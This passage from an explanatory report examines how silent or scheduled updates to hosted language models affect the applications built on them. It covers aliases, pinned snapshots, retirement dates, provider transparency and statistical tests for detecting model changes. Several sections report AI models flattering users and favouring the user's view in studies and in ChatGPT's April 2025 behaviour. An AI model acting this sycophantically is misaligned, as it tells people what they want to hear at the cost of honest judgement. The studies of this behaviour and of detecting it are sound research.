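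A model update can also do more harm to an elaborate prompt than to a simple one. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) used two fixed prompts, a plain request and one based on a rubric, to judge whether a document answers a search query. In nearly all of the six model families tested, the rubric prompt lost far more of its earlier correct judgements across successive versions. This contrasts with Ma and colleagues' results, in which the bare instruction lost accuracy in 75% of comparisons and the prompt with examples in 45%. The two studies tested different tasks and prompts, and together they don't establish a general rule about prompt length or detail.

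An operator's settings can even amplify the effect of an update. In 2023, GPT-4's accuracy on the prime-number questions fell almost four times as much with the instruction to think step by step as without it. GPT-3.5's accuracy improved by 26.6 points with the same instruction and 9.9 points without it. Operators who had found the most effective prompt for the old model may lose the most from an update.

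Operators also cannot easily predict which cases an update will break. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) examined six updates on six benchmarks. The new model's confidence was the best warning sign on multiple-choice questions and easier maths, but comparing the old and new models' probabilities worked better on harder maths and code. An operator needs access to both versions to make that comparison. Ma and colleagues found that 63.8% of regressions came on inputs where the model gave the same answer in all 20 repeated runs, so an operator who guarded only against answers that varied between runs would have missed most of them.

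Checks that run on the operator's own computers, such as software that strips stray formatting from code, are different because the model does not interpret them. But the operator still has to anticipate the kind of error the new model makes.

### Can an instruction stop flattery?

OpenAI's April 2025 patch to ChatGPT's system prompt is some evidence that an instruction can offset part of a change in weights, although OpenAI gave no measurement of the effect. In the formula, the patch belongs to s because OpenAI applied it to ChatGPT as a whole. OpenAI also wrote it after seeing the flattery. An operator's settings, p_i, could have had the same effect only if they already contained a suitable instruction, or if the operator noticed the flattery and added one.

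*SyPS* (Huang, Fu and Ren, 2026) tested a similar instruction. It put the same personal situations to nine open models in eight wordings, one of which asked for an independent judgement instead of following the user's view. This request tended to reduce sycophancy, while pleas for reassurance and signs of distress often increased it. However, sycophancy stayed high under most wordings when the user made an open-ended request for advice, and the most worrying replies from ChatGPT in April 2025 came in conversations of that kind. The request for independent judgement was in the user's message, so the same request in an operator's system prompt might work better or worse.

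How much an operator can reduce sycophancy depends heavily on the exact instruction. In *SWAY*, Bhalla and Gligorić (2026) tested six models and found that telling them not to be sycophantic brought only moderate reductions and could backfire. Teaching them to consider what they would answer if the user had suggested the opposite brought sycophancy close to zero. A skilled operator could therefore reduce sycophancy a lot, at least on models that follow the instruction properly.

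The same instruction can have very different effects on different models. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which models judged between two parties, one of whom was the user. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, strongly favoured the user, and an instruction not to be sycophantic made little difference. The same instruction made OpenAI's GPT-4.1 biased against the user. These are separate models rather than versions of one, but a provider can put quite different weights behind the same alias. An operator's instruction against flattery might work with the old weights and then do nothing, or overcorrect, with the new ones.

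*This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (Parikh, 2026) gives a better idea of how much depends on the model and how much on the wording. Parikh asked 106 models about 20 everyday decisions, such as what to name a cat, with no system prompt. One test compared the neutral question "Is Luna the better choice?" with "Luna is the better choice, right?". Adding "right?" made the older Claude 3 Haiku agree 7 points more often, but Claude Opus 4.6 agree 42 points less often. Five of the six main model families changed in this direction from their oldest releases to their newest.

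When the user said "I've settled on Luna" before asking, 105 of the 106 models agreed more often than with the neutral question. But models that strongly resisted "right?" in one wording of the neutral question tended to resist it in the others too, with correlations of 0.56 and 0.79 between wordings. The wording changed how often the models agreed as a group, but their ranking stayed largely the same. If operators' prompts work in a similar way, an update that changes a model's rank will affect all the operators who use it, even though their prompts produce different starting levels of agreement.

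Fixed guardrails did not keep sycophancy steady across Google's models either. Keough (2026), in *The Granularity Gap*, tested eight Gemini models from three generations on 350 adversarial prompts, under the same three guardrail conditions. On a scale from 1 to 5, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 1.43 for sycophancy and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview scored 1.42, but the 2.5 generation between them was markedly worse. An operator who moved from 2.0 to 2.5 might have seen sycophancy rise without changing any of their own instructions.

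### Algorithmic monoculture

Economists and computer scientists have studied a related problem called algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, imagine two firms that each hire one person from the same pool of candidates. Each firm can have its own human evaluator rank them or use a more accurate ranking from a vendor. The firms hire in random order, and each takes its highest-ranked candidate still available.

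If both firms use the vendor, they get the same list, and whichever hires second must take the vendor's second choice. A human evaluator would have given that firm an independent opinion and perhaps a favourite who was still available. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, however accurate the human evaluators are, there is a level of vendor accuracy at which each firm does better by using the vendor, whatever its rival does, even though the two firms would hire better people on average if both used humans.

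The proof depends on two conditions. When two equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, each list's top candidate must be better, on average, than its second. The firm that hires second must also do better when the first firm uses a less accurate ranking. Many natural models of ranking errors meet both conditions.

Kleinberg and Raghavan's result is often useful to people worried about shared models, but it describes a different harm. In their model, firms lose because they compete for the same candidates, even though the algorithm works as intended and the vendor's accuracy never changes. The kettle shop and the law firm do not compete. Kleinberg and Raghavan mention correlated failures under bad conditions only as background, comparing them to a disease that spreads through a single crop.

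In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) put a limit on this loss. They show that, for any number of firms and sources of advice, when every firm makes its own best choice, the total value of the people hired is at least half of the highest possible total, which they call "rather reassuring". (This is Robert Kleinberg, not Jon Kleinberg, who wrote the 2021 paper.)

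The main bound requires every source to be more likely to rank two candidates correctly than incorrectly. If a source can violate this condition without limit, the loss has no limit either. A bad update could cause such a violation by making a shared ranking systematically place weaker candidates above stronger ones. The bound also assumes that the firms knew how good their sources were when they chose them. After a silent update, they would be relying on what they knew about the old version.

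*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) comes closer to the case of hosted models, because it studies systems that share components without being identical. It is concerned with people whom every system fails, such as a job applicant whom every employer's software rejects. Its measure is the share of people whom all the systems fail, divided by the share expected if the systems failed people independently. If two systems each fail 10% of people, independence predicts that both will fail the same 1%. If both fail the same 5%, the ratio is 5.

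The same ratio can compare any two of the 1,000 deployments, with months in place of people. Each deployment fails in 1% of months, so if failures were independent, both would fail in 0.01% of months. If a shared event makes every deployment fail, both fail in 1% of months, and the ratio is 100. If the event happens in 2% of months but varied settings protect half of the deployments, both fail in 0.5% of months, and the ratio is 50.

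Bommasani and colleagues tested whether sharing components raises the ratio. They trained groups of models on loan records and US census data, using either exactly the same people for every model in a group or separate samples from the same population. The models that shared training data generally made errors on more of the same people, although overall error rates were almost identical.

Sharing a foundation model, a large general model that developers adapt to particular tasks, gave less consistent results. On photographs of celebrities, models trained from scratch failed the same people more often than models built on a shared foundation, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. Among models that shared a foundation, failures coincided most when developers left the foundation untouched and trained only a small classifier on top, and less when they retrained all of its weights.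 Writing a prompt also leaves the weights untouched, so it is probably closer to training only a classifier, though nobody tested prompts.

*Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites this work as support for the idea that a shared foundation model makes systems fail the same people. That overstates the results for shared models, which the original paper calls mixed. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) more cautiously suggested that a fault in a shared model might cause uniform failures in the systems built on it unless developers removed the fault each time they adapted the model. It called for research into the extent to which this happens.

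None of these studies covers a change over time. Bommasani and colleagues trained their systems and compared their errors, but did not replace the foundation model under working systems. An experiment to test this would take a large set of real applications, keep their settings fixed, swap the model and count how many failed together. Ma and colleagues ran a small version with four prompts, one task and one family of models, which OpenAI has since replaced.

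## Does fixing the model version keep an application unchanged?

An operator whose own settings offer little protection against new weights can delay them by pinning a snapshot. The pin doesn't block new serving code or filters, and it stops working on a date the provider chooses. The table compares four kinds of operator.

| The operator | New weights | New serving code | New filters | When the model retires |
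|---|---|---|---|---|
| calls an alias | Arrive when the provider moves the alias | Arrives | Arrive | The alias moves on, or requests fail |
| pins a snapshot | Held back | Arrives | Arrive | Requests fail |
| rents the model on Microsoft's Azure | Depends on an upgrade setting | Arrives | Arrive | Azure switches the model, or requests fail |
| runs open weights on its own machines | Only if the operator installs them | Only if the operator installs it | Only if the operator adds them | Nothing happens |

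### What an alias commits an operator to

Companies differ in which models their aliases can point to. Abraham and Bucknall quote Google's rule for Gemini that an auto-updated alias "always points to the latest stable model", so an operator who calls one accepts every later release in advance. Anthropic's aliases are narrower. For example, claude-opus-4-5 can point only to a snapshot of Opus 4.5. Anthropic used to move such aliases to a new snapshot typically within a week of its release, which left little time for testing.

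In 2023, OpenAI moved the alias gpt-4 from the March snapshot to the June one. But it lists the alias gpt-5 beside a single snapshot, from August 2025, and gives both the same shutdown date, 11 December 2026. An operator who calls gpt-5 after that date will get errors rather than a newer model.

Operators can't tell from an alias which model version it points to, so they need a published list. Abraham and Bucknall found such a list at only two of nine providers. All nine offered names with a version or date in them, but only five documented a name that an operator could pin.

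### Ten models behind deepseek-chat

The Chinese company DeepSeek kept the alias deepseek-chat through several generations of its models. Its *Change Log* records ten releases under that name between 17 May 2024 and 1 December 2025, with gaps of seven to 150 days between them. Applications that called deepseek-chat throughout this period used all ten releases without any change to their code.

Many of the changes were probably welcome. The May 2024 release raised the share of replies in valid JSON, a format that other programs can read, from 78% to 85% in DeepSeek's own tests. Other changes were a matter of taste. In March 2025 the model's writing style became more like that of R1, DeepSeek's reasoning model, and its reports became more detailed, which a firm using deepseek-chat for two-line summaries might not have wanted.

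In September 2024 DeepSeek merged its chat model with its programming model, so requests to deepseek-chat and deepseek-coder ran the same weights. Operators who had chosen different models now shared one. A year later, V3.1-Terminus reduced the mixing of Chinese and English and the stray characters that users had reported. Callers of deepseek-chat got this fix automatically, as they had presumably got the fault.

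DeepSeek gave each of the ten updates a version name and a date, so none was silent by Abraham and Bucknall's test. But DeepSeek announced each upgrade in the log only after making it, so even an operator who read the log every morning could not have tested the change before it took effect.

On 24 April 2026 DeepSeek pointed deepseek-chat to an eleventh model, V4-Flash, and announced that the name would end on 24 July. Operators could call deepseek-v4-flash instead, but that name did not pin the model, despite containing a version number. On 31 July DeepSeek put newly post-trained weights behind it, and by 10 September it was sending those requests to a different model, V4.1 Flash. Operators who had switched names to avoid a moving alias therefore got two more changes of weights within seven weeks of the old name's planned end.

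### What can change behind a pinned name

Anthropic promises that the model behind an ID "remains constant for the lifetime of that ID". The promise covers the underlying model, which can still run on faulty software. Operators who used Sonnet 4 under its dated name in August 2025 were still affected by Anthropic's serving faults. That October, Anthropic's documentation described models with the same snapshot date as "identical across all platforms". That may well be true of the weights, but the answers had recently differed between Anthropic's own API and Amazon's Bedrock. Filters can also change behind a fixed name, as they did when Claude Fable 5 returned in July 2026 with the same weights and a stricter classifier.

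Providers can also remove settings that an operator sends with each request. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists temperature, top-p and top-k as removed from the API version dated 21 October 2026, which returns an error if a request includes them. Earlier API versions still let operators set them on older models, but return an error for any non-default value on Claude 4.7 and later. An operator who wants to keep a low temperature therefore has to fix the API version as well as the model, and will still lose the setting when Anthropic retires the older models.

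Microsoft makes a stronger promise for models in general release on Azure. It describes the weights and the API as fixed and says that security patches to the software running them "don't affect outputs". This would be hard to keep literally, since even a busier server can change a word in the output. The promise is more plausible if it means that patches won't make answers worse, but operators can't check that from outside.

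Pinning a model version may still be fairly reliable from day to day, as Chauvin and colleagues' steady readings from GPT-4.1 suggest. A hosting company can also offer stronger evidence than a version name that a model hasn't changed. Abraham and Bucknall found that Replicate, which runs other developers' models, identifies each deployment by a hash, a code computed from its contents. The code changes if the contents do, and older versions remain callable. No other company in their sample offered this.

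Chatbot users usually can't pin a model version. Seven of the providers in that sample ran both a chatbot and an API, and none disclosed which dated snapshot the chatbot used. Only Mistral listed its chatbot's model updates in its developer changelog.

### The same model on another company's cloud

An operator who rents a model through a cloud company depends on that company's rules as well as the developer's. On Azure, an operator creates a deployment, gives it a name and picks a model version. Microsoft's *Working with models* describes three settings for what happens next:

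- **OnceNewDefaultVersionAvailable**: Azure moves the deployment to each new default version within two weeks of making it the default.
- **OnceCurrentVersionExpired**: Azure keeps the chosen version until it retires, then moves the deployment to the current default.
- **NoAutoUpgrade**: Azure never moves the deployment, which stops working when the version retires.

Microsoft gives customers at least two weeks' notice before it changes a default model version. If an operator picks a specific version but leaves the upgrade setting alone, the setting defaults to OnceCurrentVersionExpired, and Azure upgrades the model when that version expires. Customers who reserve capacity in advance are an exception and must upgrade manually.

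The default setting keeps an application running, but it can also hide the change of model. If the kettle shop had named its deployment "refunds", its code would still call "refunds" after the switch, and a different model would answer customers. On OpenAI's own API, the shop would get errors instead. An outage is worse for customers at first, but the shop would almost certainly notice it.

Microsoft made a switch of this kind on Azure on 31 March 2026, when it retired the May and August 2024 snapshots of GPT-4o on the Standard deployment type and upgraded them to GPT-5.1. Standard had not offered GPT-5.1 in the eight affected regions before the upgrade, so an operator who wanted to test it first would have had to use another deployment type. Microsoft's June schedule gives 1 October for the same two snapshots, perhaps because other deployment types kept them longer. OpenAI scheduled its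 own shutdown of the May snapshot for 23 October 2026 and planned to keep the August one until 14 January 2027.

Claude 3 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in March 2024, had a different end date on each of three platforms. Anthropic gave notice on 19 February 2026 and retired the model from its own API 60 days later, on 20 April. Google Cloud set its shutdown for 23 August and limited the model to existing customers, according to *Model deprecations (MaaS)*. Abraham and Bucknall found that Bedrock listed it until 10 September, 143 days after Anthropic retired it. The gap was longer for Cohere's Command R, whose listed end date on Bedrock was about eleven months after Cohere retired it.

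Operators who used Claude 3 Haiku through Amazon had nearly five extra months to replace it. Anthropic advises cloud customers to check which dates apply to them rather than rely on its emails.

A model that stays available longer on another cloud may not behave the same way there. Azure's content filter is one reason, and numerical precision is another. Together AI serves OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b in a 4-bit format called MXFP4, while Groq serves the same weights at a precision it does not disclose. Of the seven hosting companies that Abraham and Bucknall examined, only Together AI published the precision it used for each model.

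### Retirement turns a delay into a deadline

An application can use a fixed model version only until the provider stops serving it. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three months for specialised versions, but previews may get only two weeks. Anthropic promises 60 days. Microsoft also gives at least 60 days' notice, but it sets the retirement date when a model launches, normally 18 months ahead, and grants no extensions. It has scheduled GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 to retire after only a year.

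OpenAI makes an exception to its notice periods for safety and compliance, and it has not always given six months. On 14 October 2026 it announced that the remaining GPT-4o snapshots and GPT-4.1 would shut down on 14 January 2027, three months later. A developer on OpenAI's forum protested that this was "without required notice". OpenAI listed no reason alongside the dates. It says developers may in some cases be able to keep using a model after its shutdown by buying dedicated capacity, which is more likely to help a bank than a small shop.

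Operators need the notice period to test a successor, but the recommended successor can change while they are testing it. In August 2026 OpenAI was recommending GPT-5.6 Sol to users of GPT-5. By November, with less than a month until GPT-5's retirement, it was recommending GPT-6.1 Sol. Microsoft names a replacement only 90 to 120 days before retirement because a model chosen earlier might no longer be the best option. That concern is reasonable, but the policy leaves operators three or four months to adapt prompts they may have spent a year refining.

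How much pinning protects an application depends on how long a fault lasts. Suppose 1,000 deployments use one model, with 600 pinned to the current snapshot and 400 using an alias. If the provider points the alias to a new snapshot that contains a fault, the fault reaches those 400 deployments on the first day. If the provider later retires the old snapshot before fixing the fault, and the other 600 deployments move to the new one, the fault reaches all 1,000.

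The 600 deployments on the old snapshot avoid the fault altogether if the provider repairs it before that snapshot retires. If the repair takes 90 days and the old snapshot stays available for six months, the fault affects only the other 400 deployments, for a total of 400 × 90 = 36,000 deployment-days. If the old snapshot instead retires on day 30, the 600 also have the fault for 60 days each, which adds another 36,000 deployment-days and doubles the total.

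Pinning therefore works best against faults that someone quickly notices and agrees to fix. It helps much less with a gradual change in the model's character, or a change that the provider considers an improvement, because each successor is likely to have it too. The 60% matters only when the weights change. If the provider put a faulty filter in front of both snapshots, it would affect all 1,000 deployments on the first day.

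In practice the 600 would not all move on the last day. Careful operators would switch early, one at a time, and some would find the fault and warn the rest or choose a different model. The deadline still limits how long anyone can wait. Anthropic acknowledges some of the downsides of retirement, including that users must leave models they value and that researchers can no longer continue a study. It has committed to preserving its models' weights and hopes to make old models available again at some point, but operators can't count on that when they plan.

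### Fine-tuned models lose their base

Fine-tuning gives an operator its own version of the weights, but the provider still decides when that version shuts down. OpenAI shuts down a fine-tuned model on the same day as its base model. If the kettle shop had fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini on its past conversations, it would lose that model on 14 January 2027. The shop would still have the conversations, but it would have to train another model on them.

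OpenAI closed fine-tuning to new customers in May 2026 and will end it for existing customers on 6 January 2027, eight days before GPT-4.1 mini shuts down. After fine-tuning ends, operators can keep using their fine-tuned models until OpenAI retires the base models, but they can't create new ones through OpenAI's ordinary service. To reproduce behaviour lost when a model retires, they would have to use prompts or train a model elsewhere.

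Azure gives customers more time. Microsoft sets separate dates for the end of training and the end of use, and it plans to keep fine-tuned versions of GPT-4.1 mini running until 14 October 2027, a year after the base model's scheduled retirement and nine months after OpenAI's shutdown. When Microsoft extended support for fine-tuned GPT-4o, it explained that not every customer could retrain and evaluate a replacement in the few months left. Two models fine-tuned on the same data from the same base model can therefore have quite different lifespans, depending on which company did the training.

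### When a company withdraws a model

A company can also remove a model with little or no warning. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed several older models from ChatGPT at once, including GPT-4o. VentureBeat describes widespread confusion and disrupted work. Willison pointed out that suddenly losing a model could be unpleasant for someone who relied on it for life advice. According to The Decoder, OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers after strong protests.

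In a later post announcing GPT-4o's second retirement from ChatGPT, OpenAI (2026) explained why it had restored the model. Some subscribers had said they needed more time to move important work, such as developing creative ideas, and that they preferred GPT-4o's warmth. OpenAI did not explain the original removal. It published the post on 29 January and retired the model on 13 February, giving users fifteen days' notice.

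OpenAI said it removed GPT-4o the second time because newer models now had more personality and more ways to adjust it, and because only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. If that figure is a share of all ChatGPT users, the total includes everyone on the free service, who could not choose GPT-4o after August.

The removal did not affect every deployment of the model. OpenAI let business and education customers keep GPT-4o in custom GPTs until 3 April. In the API, OpenAI shut down the alias chatgpt-4o-latest on 17 February, after three months' notice, but kept the dated snapshots available. An operator who had pinned the November 2024 snapshot could keep using it for eleven months after ChatGPT's users lost GPT-4o.

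Pinning the model name did not protect operators when Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5 for 19 days in June 2026 because of the US export controls. Anthropic lists claude-fable-5 as a model that will retire no sooner than 9 June 2027, but that commitment does not cover suspensions. Operators could not have had 60 days' notice, because the model had existed for less than two weeks. OpenAI and Microsoft also reserve the right to retire a model faster for safety or compliance reasons. An operator whose application cannot be interrupted for that long needs a second model that already works with it.

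### Running the weights oneself

Operators that download a model's weights and run them on their own machines are not affected by any of these dates. DeepSeek published the weights of R1 in January 2025. Anyone who kept a copy could have used that version for the rest of the year, while operators who called DeepSeek's alias deepseek-reasoner went through five upgrades. Operators can also keep using a model they fine-tuned on their own machines for as long as they want.

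But a company that hosts an open model can still retire or replace it. Microsoft scheduled the largest Llama 3.1 model to leave Azure on 13 June 2026 and the original DeepSeek-R1 on 13 August. Abraham and Bucknall report that Groq automatically sends requests for older Llama models to newer ones. Operators who rented these models had no more control over the date than OpenAI's customers, although they could look for another host or download the weights.

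An operator that runs the weights itself also has to buy or rent machines, maintain the serving code and provide any filters. It can still change its results by accident, since a new chip or a new version of the serving software may change how numbers are rounded. It gets no fixes unless someone installs them, so each fault remains until a member of staff finds it.

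## How can outsiders tell that a model has changed?

An operator who rents a model can't inspect its weights or serving code, but can read what the provider publishes or measure the model's answers and look for a difference. Providers publish a lot, but almost none of it shows which model is answering a given request.

### What providers publish

Abraham and Bucknall turned their 2026 survey into a scorecard of 29 questions about topics such as version names, changelogs (dated lists of changes), retirement and safety evaluations. They scored nine companies that sell access to their own models, and used four further questions to score seven companies that host other developers' models. They counted only evidence that outsiders can see, such as documentation, terms of service, API replies and archived web pages. One person scored the companies and a co-author then checked that the evidence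 supported each score, which is a weaker safeguard than having two people score separately.

| What an outsider can find | Providers, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Model names with a version or date | 9 |
| A changelog | 8 |
| Safety results with numbers | 7 |
| Safety comparisons between versions | 6 |
| A documented name that an operator can pin | 5 |
| Terms that leave benchmarking unrestricted | 3 |
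| A list of the snapshots that aliases point to | 2 |
| A changelog that points out safety-relevant changes | 2 |
| A safety report that names the exact snapshot tested | 1, in part |
| A way to match an API reply to the evaluation of that exact model | 0 |
| A usage policy tied to particular model versions | 0 |

The average was 16.4 points out of a possible 37. OpenAI had the highest total, 23, and Meta the lowest, 8. Cohere scored 22, but its percentage was slightly higher than OpenAI's because two questions about chatbots did not apply to Cohere.

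Most of the nine providers publish detailed safety results, and Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.7 runs to more than 200 pages, so general secrecy doesn't explain the low scores. An operator with a malfunctioning application most needs to know about changes to a model already in service, but the providers' changelogs record these much less reliably than new models and prices. A low score isn't evidence of misconduct, since a provider may keep careful records that it doesn't publish.

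*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) found that what happens to models after release was among the areas major developers were least open about. Their average transparency score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, though part of the fall may be because the index added new questions and companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI in 2025.

### The model tested and the model served

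A bank that chooses a model because of its published safety results needs to know that the same model is answering its customers. Abraham and Bucknall call this link between the tested model and the one in use a chain of custody. To establish it, an outsider would have to trace the model name in an API reply to the exact snapshot that the provider tested, and then to the usage policy that applied to that snapshot. Abraham and Bucknall could not complete the chain for any of the nine providers.

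Outsiders can't always match published test scores to a specific version of a model. For example, OpenAI published a safety report on GPT-5 with scores for systems it called gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main. Its API offers a snapshot called gpt-5-2025-08-07, but OpenAI does not state in the report which snapshot produced the scores. An auditor could reasonably guess that it was this one, since its date falls in the month GPT-5 launched, but could not confirm it.

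Anthropic comes closest to closing the gap. It names a fixed version of Opus 4.7 and states that it ran the evaluations on the final released snapshot. But some of its results on dangerous capabilities are the highest scores from several internal snapshots, including some without safeguards. This is a sensible way to estimate the worst case, but the scores don't describe the product operators use. Operators also have to trust Anthropic that the model named in a reply is the one that produced it.

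Replicate gives its deployments content hashes. An evaluator could record the hash on the day of a test and check later whether it has changed. The evaluator would still have to trust Replicate to compute the hash from the files it is actually running.

Cryptography can reduce how much outsiders need to trust the provider. Chauvin and colleagues describe zkLLM, a scheme that lets a provider prove that a reply came from particular weights. A proof takes several minutes for a model with 13 billion weights, which is far too long for a support assistant. Another scheme, TOPLOC, requires less computation but still needs the provider's cooperation.

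A provider's terms may restrict outsiders who want to measure the model themselves. Cohere scored well on disclosure, but it bars customers from using its service "for any other benchmarking or competitive purposes". OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI restrict using their services to develop competing products, and Abraham and Bucknall count these clauses too because a company could plausibly apply them to benchmarking. The three providers without such terms (by elimination Meta, DeepSeek and AI21) all scored 15 points or fewer on the scorecard.

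Of the six terms that might restrict benchmarking, only Cohere's does so outright. The other five probably don't affect a shop that checks whether its refund assistant still works, because the shop isn't building a rival model. Researchers who publish comparisons and companies that compete with the provider have more reason to worry. In July 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude under a clause of this kind, and press reports listed benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns.

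### Tracking a model's probabilities

A model's replies vary by chance, so a useful test compares a batch of replies from before a suspected change with a batch from after it, and checks whether they differ by more than chance would explain.

Chauvin and colleagues do this with probabilities instead of text. Some APIs return, with each token, the probabilities that the model assigned to the most likely candidates, usually 5 to 20 of them. The API gives these as log probabilities, using the natural logarithm, so 60% becomes −0.51 and 30% becomes −1.20. The numbers vary slightly between requests, but their average should stay the same unless the model or its software changes.

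The method, called log-probability tracking, has four steps. The tester sends the same short prompt many times in each of two periods, asking for a single token each time. For every candidate token, the tester averages the log probability within each period. The next step is to take the absolute difference between a token's two averages, and then the mean of those differences over all the tokens:

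S = (1/n) × Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|

Here n is the number of tokens, and aᵢ and bᵢ are the averages for token i in the first and second periods. The tester then checks whether S is larger than chance would produce.

Suppose the kettle shop does this with a short refund question. It takes four readings in each period and follows two possible first words. (The numbers are invented.)

| | "Yes": readings | Average | "Sorry": readings | Average |
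|---|---|---|---|---|
| First period | −0.50, −0.52, −0.51, −0.51 | −0.51 | −1.20, −1.18, −1.22, −1.20 | −1.20 |
| Second period | −0.60, −0.62, −0.61, −0.61 | −0.61 | −1.05, −1.03, −1.07, −1.05 | −1.05 |

The averages differ by 0.10 for "Yes" and 0.15 for "Sorry", so S is 0.125. To judge whether that is large, the shop pools all eight readings and recalculates S for each of the 70 ways to split them into two labelled groups of four. If nothing had changed between the periods, every split would be equally likely. Only two splits give an S as large as 0.125, the real one and the same one with the labels swapped. The chance of such a result with an unchanged model is therefore 2 in 70, or about 3%. Many researchers treat anything below 5% as a sign of a real difference.

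With more readings, there are too many possible groupings to try them all, so a computer shuffles the readings at random many times. On some requests, an API may also leave a token out of its list of most likely tokens. Chauvin and colleagues then use the lowest log probability on that list for the missing token, because its actual log probability can't be higher.

Probabilities carry much more information than the words the serving code picks from them. In the example, the probability of "Yes" fell from 60% to 54%. If the shop had only counted how often replies began with "Yes", it would have needed about 1,000 replies from each period to have an 80% chance of noticing the drop.

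Chauvin and colleagues detect model changes with the single-letter prompt "x" almost as well as with longer prompts. This works because fine-tuning, like quantization, usually alters nearly all of a model's weights, so it shifts the model's output probabilities on unrelated subjects too.

### How well the method finds small changes

To test their method for detecting model changes, Chauvin and colleagues took five open models, with between 0.5 and 8 billion weights, and made 58 altered versions of each. They fine-tuned some, deleted a share of the weights in others, and added random noise to the rest. They mixed in unrelated requests to imitate a busy server. Then they compared their method with two alternatives, using ten samples per prompt from both the original and the altered model.

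One alternative was an ordinary ability test of 100 multiple-choice questions on abstract algebra. The other was model equality testing, which uses the text of whole replies. Gao, Liang and Guestrin developed it in *Model Equality Testing* (2024) for services that don't return probabilities.

Model equality testing starts by counting the positions at which two replies have the same token. Suppose the old replies are "Yes we can" and "Yes we will", and the new ones are "Sorry we can" and "Sorry we will". The two old replies match at two positions, as do the two new ones, while an old reply and a new one match at 1.5 positions on average. The difference between the batches is measured by adding the matches within the old replies to those within the new ones, then subtracting twice the average matches between old and new, which gives 2 + 2 − 2 × 1.5 = 1. If both batches came from the same model,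 this measure would be close to zero on average. Shuffling can again show how often chance would produce a value this large.

| Method | What the tester sends | Tokens per comparison | AUC | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | One letter, for one token back | 48 | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions | 100 questions, for 5 tokens each | about 220,000 | 0.878 | $332 |
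| Model equality testing | 25 prompts, for 50 tokens each | about 49,000 | 0.670 | $146 |

AUC, the area under the ROC curve, measures how well a score separates changed models from unchanged ones. It is the chance that comparing a model with an altered version gives a higher score than comparing the model with itself. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect method gives 1. Log-probability tracking has an AUC of about 0.915.

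The yearly costs assume one round of requests every hour, at the prices Chauvin and colleagues used for GPT-4.1. The new method's advantage is clearer in cost than in accuracy. Its AUC could plausibly be between 0.864 and 0.958, and the algebra questions' AUC between 0.802 and 0.944, so the two may be about equally accurate on models like these.

The methods differ greatly in how well they detect very small changes, which the average doesn't show. When Chauvin and colleagues deleted weights from models, model equality testing reliably detected the change only once half the weights were gone. The algebra questions required deleting one weight in 16, and log-probability tracking no more than one in 1,024. Log-probability tracking could also detect a single step of fine-tuning. All three methods struggled with LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources and makes much smaller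 adjustments. In one model, a single LoRA step changed the weights about 3,000 times less than an ordinary fine-tuning step did.

The method's inventors designed the benchmark behind these results, and all the models tested were far smaller than those the largest providers sell. The benchmark also emphasizes tiny changes, which makes model equality testing look worse than it would on many real changes. In simulations by Gao and colleagues, the test detected changes such as 4-bit and 8-bit quantization, or a hidden watermark in the text, with a median success rate of 77.4%, again using ten samples per prompt.

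Gao and colleagues also ran their test on commercial services in the summer of 2024. They compared four of Meta's Llama models, as served by nine companies, with the weights Meta had published. They checked 31 endpoints, each being one model served by one company, for less than a dollar each. At 11 of them, the replies differed from those of the published weights. Chance would account for only one or two of those differences at the 5% false-alarm rate used in their simulations. Some endpoints' replies were further from those of Meta's weights than a different model's would have been.

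A model equality test gives stronger evidence when it finds a difference than when it finds a match, because a match shows only that the replies are alike on the prompts in the test. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) describes the use of this test on three unofficial resellers of well-known models. At one of them, the replies sold as GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini differed from the official models' replies on two sets of hard questions.

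### What four months of monitoring found

In 2025 Chauvin and colleagues used log-probability tracking to monitor 189 endpoints from ten companies. They queried each endpoint hourly over a period of more than four months, though they didn't monitor every endpoint for the whole period. They found 37 suspected changes across 29 endpoints and seven companies, an average of 0.86 per endpoint per year.

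| Company | Endpoints | Endpoint-years watched | Suspected changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chutes | 71 | 13.0 | 11 |
| Fireworks | 14 | 4.1 | 9 |
| Nebius | 36 | 8.2 | 7 |
| Lambda | 18 | 3.2 | 6 |
| Azure | 4 | 1.6 | 2 |
| Crusoe | 4 | 1.1 | 1 |
| xAI | 14 | 2.8 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 19 | 6.9 | 0 |
| Hyperbolic | 8 | 1.8 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |

The rule for raising an alarm was much stricter than the shuffle test. Every hour, Chauvin and colleagues compared the latest 24 readings with the 24 before them. They reported a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. An S of 1.0 means that the tokens' probabilities changed by a factor of about 2.7 on average. The kettle shop's S of 0.125 was far below that threshold. The strict rule limited false alarms but made the method much less sensitive than it had been in the laboratory.

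OpenAI's clean record should therefore reassure operators about large changes but not small ones. The 6.9 years are also spread across 19 endpoints, each watched for about four months on average. At the overall rate, they would have produced about six alarms rather than none, so they do seem to have been steadier than most. One of them, which served the August 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o, showed no change between June and December 2025, while Azure's GPT-4o endpoint showed one. Microsoft may have changed its own serving software or moved the endpoint to a newer snapshot, but the data cannot show which.

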